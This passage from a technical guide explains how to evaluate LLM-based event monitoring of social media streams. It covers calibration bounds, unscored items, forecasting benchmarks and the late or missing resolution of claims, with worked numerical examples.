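Some systems use a cheap model to watch a stream and call an expensive language model only when the cheap model's score exceeds a threshold. Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, proved a limit on how many critical events such a system can miss. The limit applies if the score is a probability that is never wrong by more than a known calibration error:

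share of events missed ≤ (threshold + calibration error) ÷ base rate

If the threshold and the calibration error are both 0.01, a check that triggers no call has a score of at most 0.01, so its true chance of containing an event is at most 0.02. Missed events therefore make up at most 2% of all checks. Dividing that 2% by the base rate gives the maximum share of events that the system misses.

If events occur in 20% of checks, the system can miss at most 0.02 ÷ 0.2, or 10%, of them. If they occur in 0.1% of checks, the bound is 0.02 ÷ 0.001, or 2,000%, which guarantees nothing because no system can miss more than 100% of events. To guarantee that the system misses at most 10% of these rarer events, the threshold and the calibration error would have to add up to 0.0001 or less.

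Perfect calibration alone doesn't solve this. A system that always reports the base rate of 0.001 has no calibration error, but it never reaches a threshold of 0.01, so it misses every event. The bound covers the worst case, though, and a system can do far better. For example, the earlier detector has 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. If it watches for an event that occurs in 1 of 10,000 checks and reports the correct probability each time (about 1% after an alert and almost zero otherwise), a threshold of 0.5% catches 99% of events, even though the bound would still allow it to miss all of them.

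The formula uses the largest calibration error at any score, whereas the ECE is an average. A score that a system gives in only 1 of 1,000 checks could be wrong by 50 percentage points and add just 0.0005 to the ECE. Putting a published ECE into the formula therefore doesn't give a guarantee.

Wang tested the approach mainly on simulated data from aircraft engines wearing out, with a smaller test on network intrusions, but did not test it on chatter. The proof applies to any stream that meets its conditions, but the experimental results may not carry over to chatter. On the engine data, the best of four methods had an expected calibration error of 0.061, 61 times a base rate of 0.001. Chatter would probably be harder, because a joke or a redesigned website can suddenly change what a given score means.

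### Keeping every item in the count

A system has to decide whether a post is about an event before it can estimate whether that event is real. *When Inputs Receive No Score* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small language models on the first task. A news report about an earthquake counts as being about an event, but safety tips that mention the same earthquake don't. Personal events such as a delayed flight could also count, and the researchers did not check whether the events were real.

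People labelled 602 test items: 302 from a targeted collection, 200 chosen at random from ten minutes of Bluesky posts, and 100 chosen to be difficult. Only 32 of the 200 random posts (16%) qualified, as did 20% of a separate set of 1,600 random posts labelled mostly by AI. In the targeted collection, 69% qualified, so a test on that collection alone would greatly overstate how many posts in a live stream qualify.

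Zhou and colleagues compared several methods. The direct method asks the model about the whole post. Another method first asks the model to extract phrases that describe events and then judges those phrases. Retention is the share of qualifying items that the system keeps, and the false acceptance rate is the share of other items that it wrongly lets in. These are the results for three of the models on the targeted collection:

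| Model | Method | Items scored | Retention | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Direct | 302 of 302 | 99% | 77% |
| | Extract first | 211 of 302 | 72% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct | 302 of 302 | 96% | 53% |
| | Extract first | 283 of 302 | 91% | 29% |
| Gemma3-12B | Direct | 302 of 302 | 96% | 41% |
| | Extract first | 297 of 302 | 94% | 55% |

Across all six models, direct retention ranged from 74% to 99% and false acceptance from 25% to 77%. About 88% of the items that Qwen3's extract-first method let in qualified. If its error rates stayed the same on the random Bluesky posts, that share would drop to about 37%, because so few of those posts qualified to begin with.

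The "items scored" column reveals missing scores, which many evaluations hide. With the extract-first method, Phi-4-mini gave no score to 91 items, usually because it found no event phrase in them. It kept 150 of the 163 qualifying items it scored, or 92%, but the stream contained 209 qualifying items, so it kept only 72% overall. Leaving unscored items out of the denominator would make a system that loses more than a quarter of the relevant posts look excellent, and would reward it for failing to score difficult posts.

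Lowering the threshold can't recover an item that has no score. In the small set used to choose thresholds, Phi-4-mini's extract-first method gave scores to only 10 of the 12 qualifying items, so no threshold could have reached the target of keeping 90%. Repairing the extraction step can help, but it can also increase false acceptance. With Mistral-7B, one repair raised retention from 86% to 99% and false acceptance from 73% to 93%, because more items reached the unchanged threshold.

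Thresholds chosen from few examples are also unreliable. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold for Qwen2.5-7B's direct method using 30 items, then reset it using 100 different ones. The model's scores didn't change, but the new threshold raised false acceptance from 25% to 91%.

A monitoring system should report whether it accepted, rejected or did not score each item it receives. Posts in a rare language, or with a photograph and no text, may be especially likely to go unscored, and some of them will come from witnesses.

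### How well calibrated are language models?

At the end of 2025, leading models were poorly calibrated about current events. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five of them on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, about events that happened after their training data ended. All five were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.12, the same as for the 20 invented claims. GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.395 at its highest reasoning setting. Only one model had a better Brier score than it would have had by always predicting the base rate.

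*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on five real stories, including a conflict between the United States and Iran and the American ban on TikTok. It replaced the names and shifted the dates so that the models would have to forecast what happened next instead of remembering it. At 25 points in each story, the models saw only what had happened so far and estimated the probability of later events.

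The benchmark's "calibration" score measures average absolute error, which isn't calibration in the usual sense and rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest answer of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while an answer of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. On the 20 invented claims, the overconfident system would score 66 points and the base rate 58, the reverse of their order under the Brier score. Changing the six overconfident answers from 90% to 50% would leave the 66 unchanged. On the benchmark itself, GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 75.3 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro shared last place with 62.5. Answering 50% to everything scores 50.

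The benchmark's base-rate rule scored 53.8, well below every model. The models look much better here than in Nel's result, but the scoring may explain part of the difference. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same when the researchers rescored the answers with Brier scores.

The models overestimated the chance that a story in the news would keep producing events in the near future, which is the mistake one would expect from a system that gives too much weight to heavy chatter. They also gave real events probabilities that were too low. On average, they gave about 60% to events that happened and 24% to events that didn't, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave 46% and 16%. About half of the events in the test happened, so Opus 4.8's average estimate should have been near 50%, but it was about 31%. Such low estimates could be an advantage in a live stream where most candidate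 events are false.

Specialized forecasting systems have caught up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still beat every model on the ForecastBench test. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with them, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found only a tiny difference between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots in a separate tournament.

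These systems search for evidence and often combine several models, so their success doesn't show that a single model's first answer about a spike is reliable. Some are also given a current market price, which a monitoring system wouldn't have when 46 posts about smoke appear. ForecastBench's market questions include this price, and Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of 527 forecasters had clearly beaten it.

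Writing style can also worsen a model's calibration. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested fake-news detectors on articles rewritten in different styles. A style typical of unreliable sources raised the expected calibration error by 0.21 to 0.38, while a reliable-looking style changed it by −0.03 to +0.12. A system that is well calibrated on news articles could therefore be much less so on excited posts from witnesses, and its operators should measure calibration separately for each.

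### When the truth comes late or never

Every score so far depends on someone eventually learning what happened, so the system should record how it will settle each claim before it knows the answer. For Eastfield, the rule might be to check the fire brigade's log and the plant's accident report after 30 days, and to count the claim as true if either records a fire there that started in the stated period. Without a rule set in advance, a lenient judge could later count a minor incident, such as food burning in the staff kitchen.

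*AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information often leaks into tests on past events. The model may have seen the outcome in training, or its search tool may return an article from the following week. Scoring claims that the system stored when it made them avoids this problem, but it means waiting for the outcomes.

Scoring too early biases the results because true claims often settle sooner. Suppose a system gives each of 100 claims a 50% probability, and half are true. After three hours, officials have confirmed 30 of the true claims and ruled out five of the false ones. Of the 35 settled claims, 86% are true, so the system looks much too cautious even though it is perfectly calibrated. Waiting until all claims made in the same week have reached their deadline avoids this bias. ForecastBench publishes provisional rankings after about ten days and final ones after 50, which is a reasonable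 compromise if readers know whether the rankings they see are final.

Some claims are never confirmed or refuted. Suppose that of 100 claims made with 70% confidence, 55 prove true, 25 prove false and 20 remain unknown. The true share could be anywhere from 55% to 75%, and the system should report that range. Leaving out the unknown claims would give 55 of 80, or 69%, and make the system's calibration look excellent when it may not be. Counting every unknown claim as false would be worse than leaving it unresolved, since a system trained on those labels would learn to predict that nothing happens in places where nobody investigates.

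Thoroughly investigating a few of the unknown claims can narrow the range. If investigators choose ten of the 20 at random and find that two were true, the best estimate for all 20 is four, and the overall share becomes 59%. By that estimate, the system was overconfident by about 11 points, an error that would be missed by counting only the settled claims. Investigators should sample rejected and unscored items in the same way.

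A system's estimates can be partly checked without learning which events were real. Before the agent looks at the fire brigade's feed, it has about a 15% chance of finding an entry, which would raise its estimate to 95%, and an 85% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is about the 20% it started with. Over many claims, upward and downward revisions should balance out in the same way. If a system's estimates average 40% at first and 25% an hour later, its first estimates were probably too high. A system that never revises its estimates would also pass this test, so passing doesn't show that the estimates are good.
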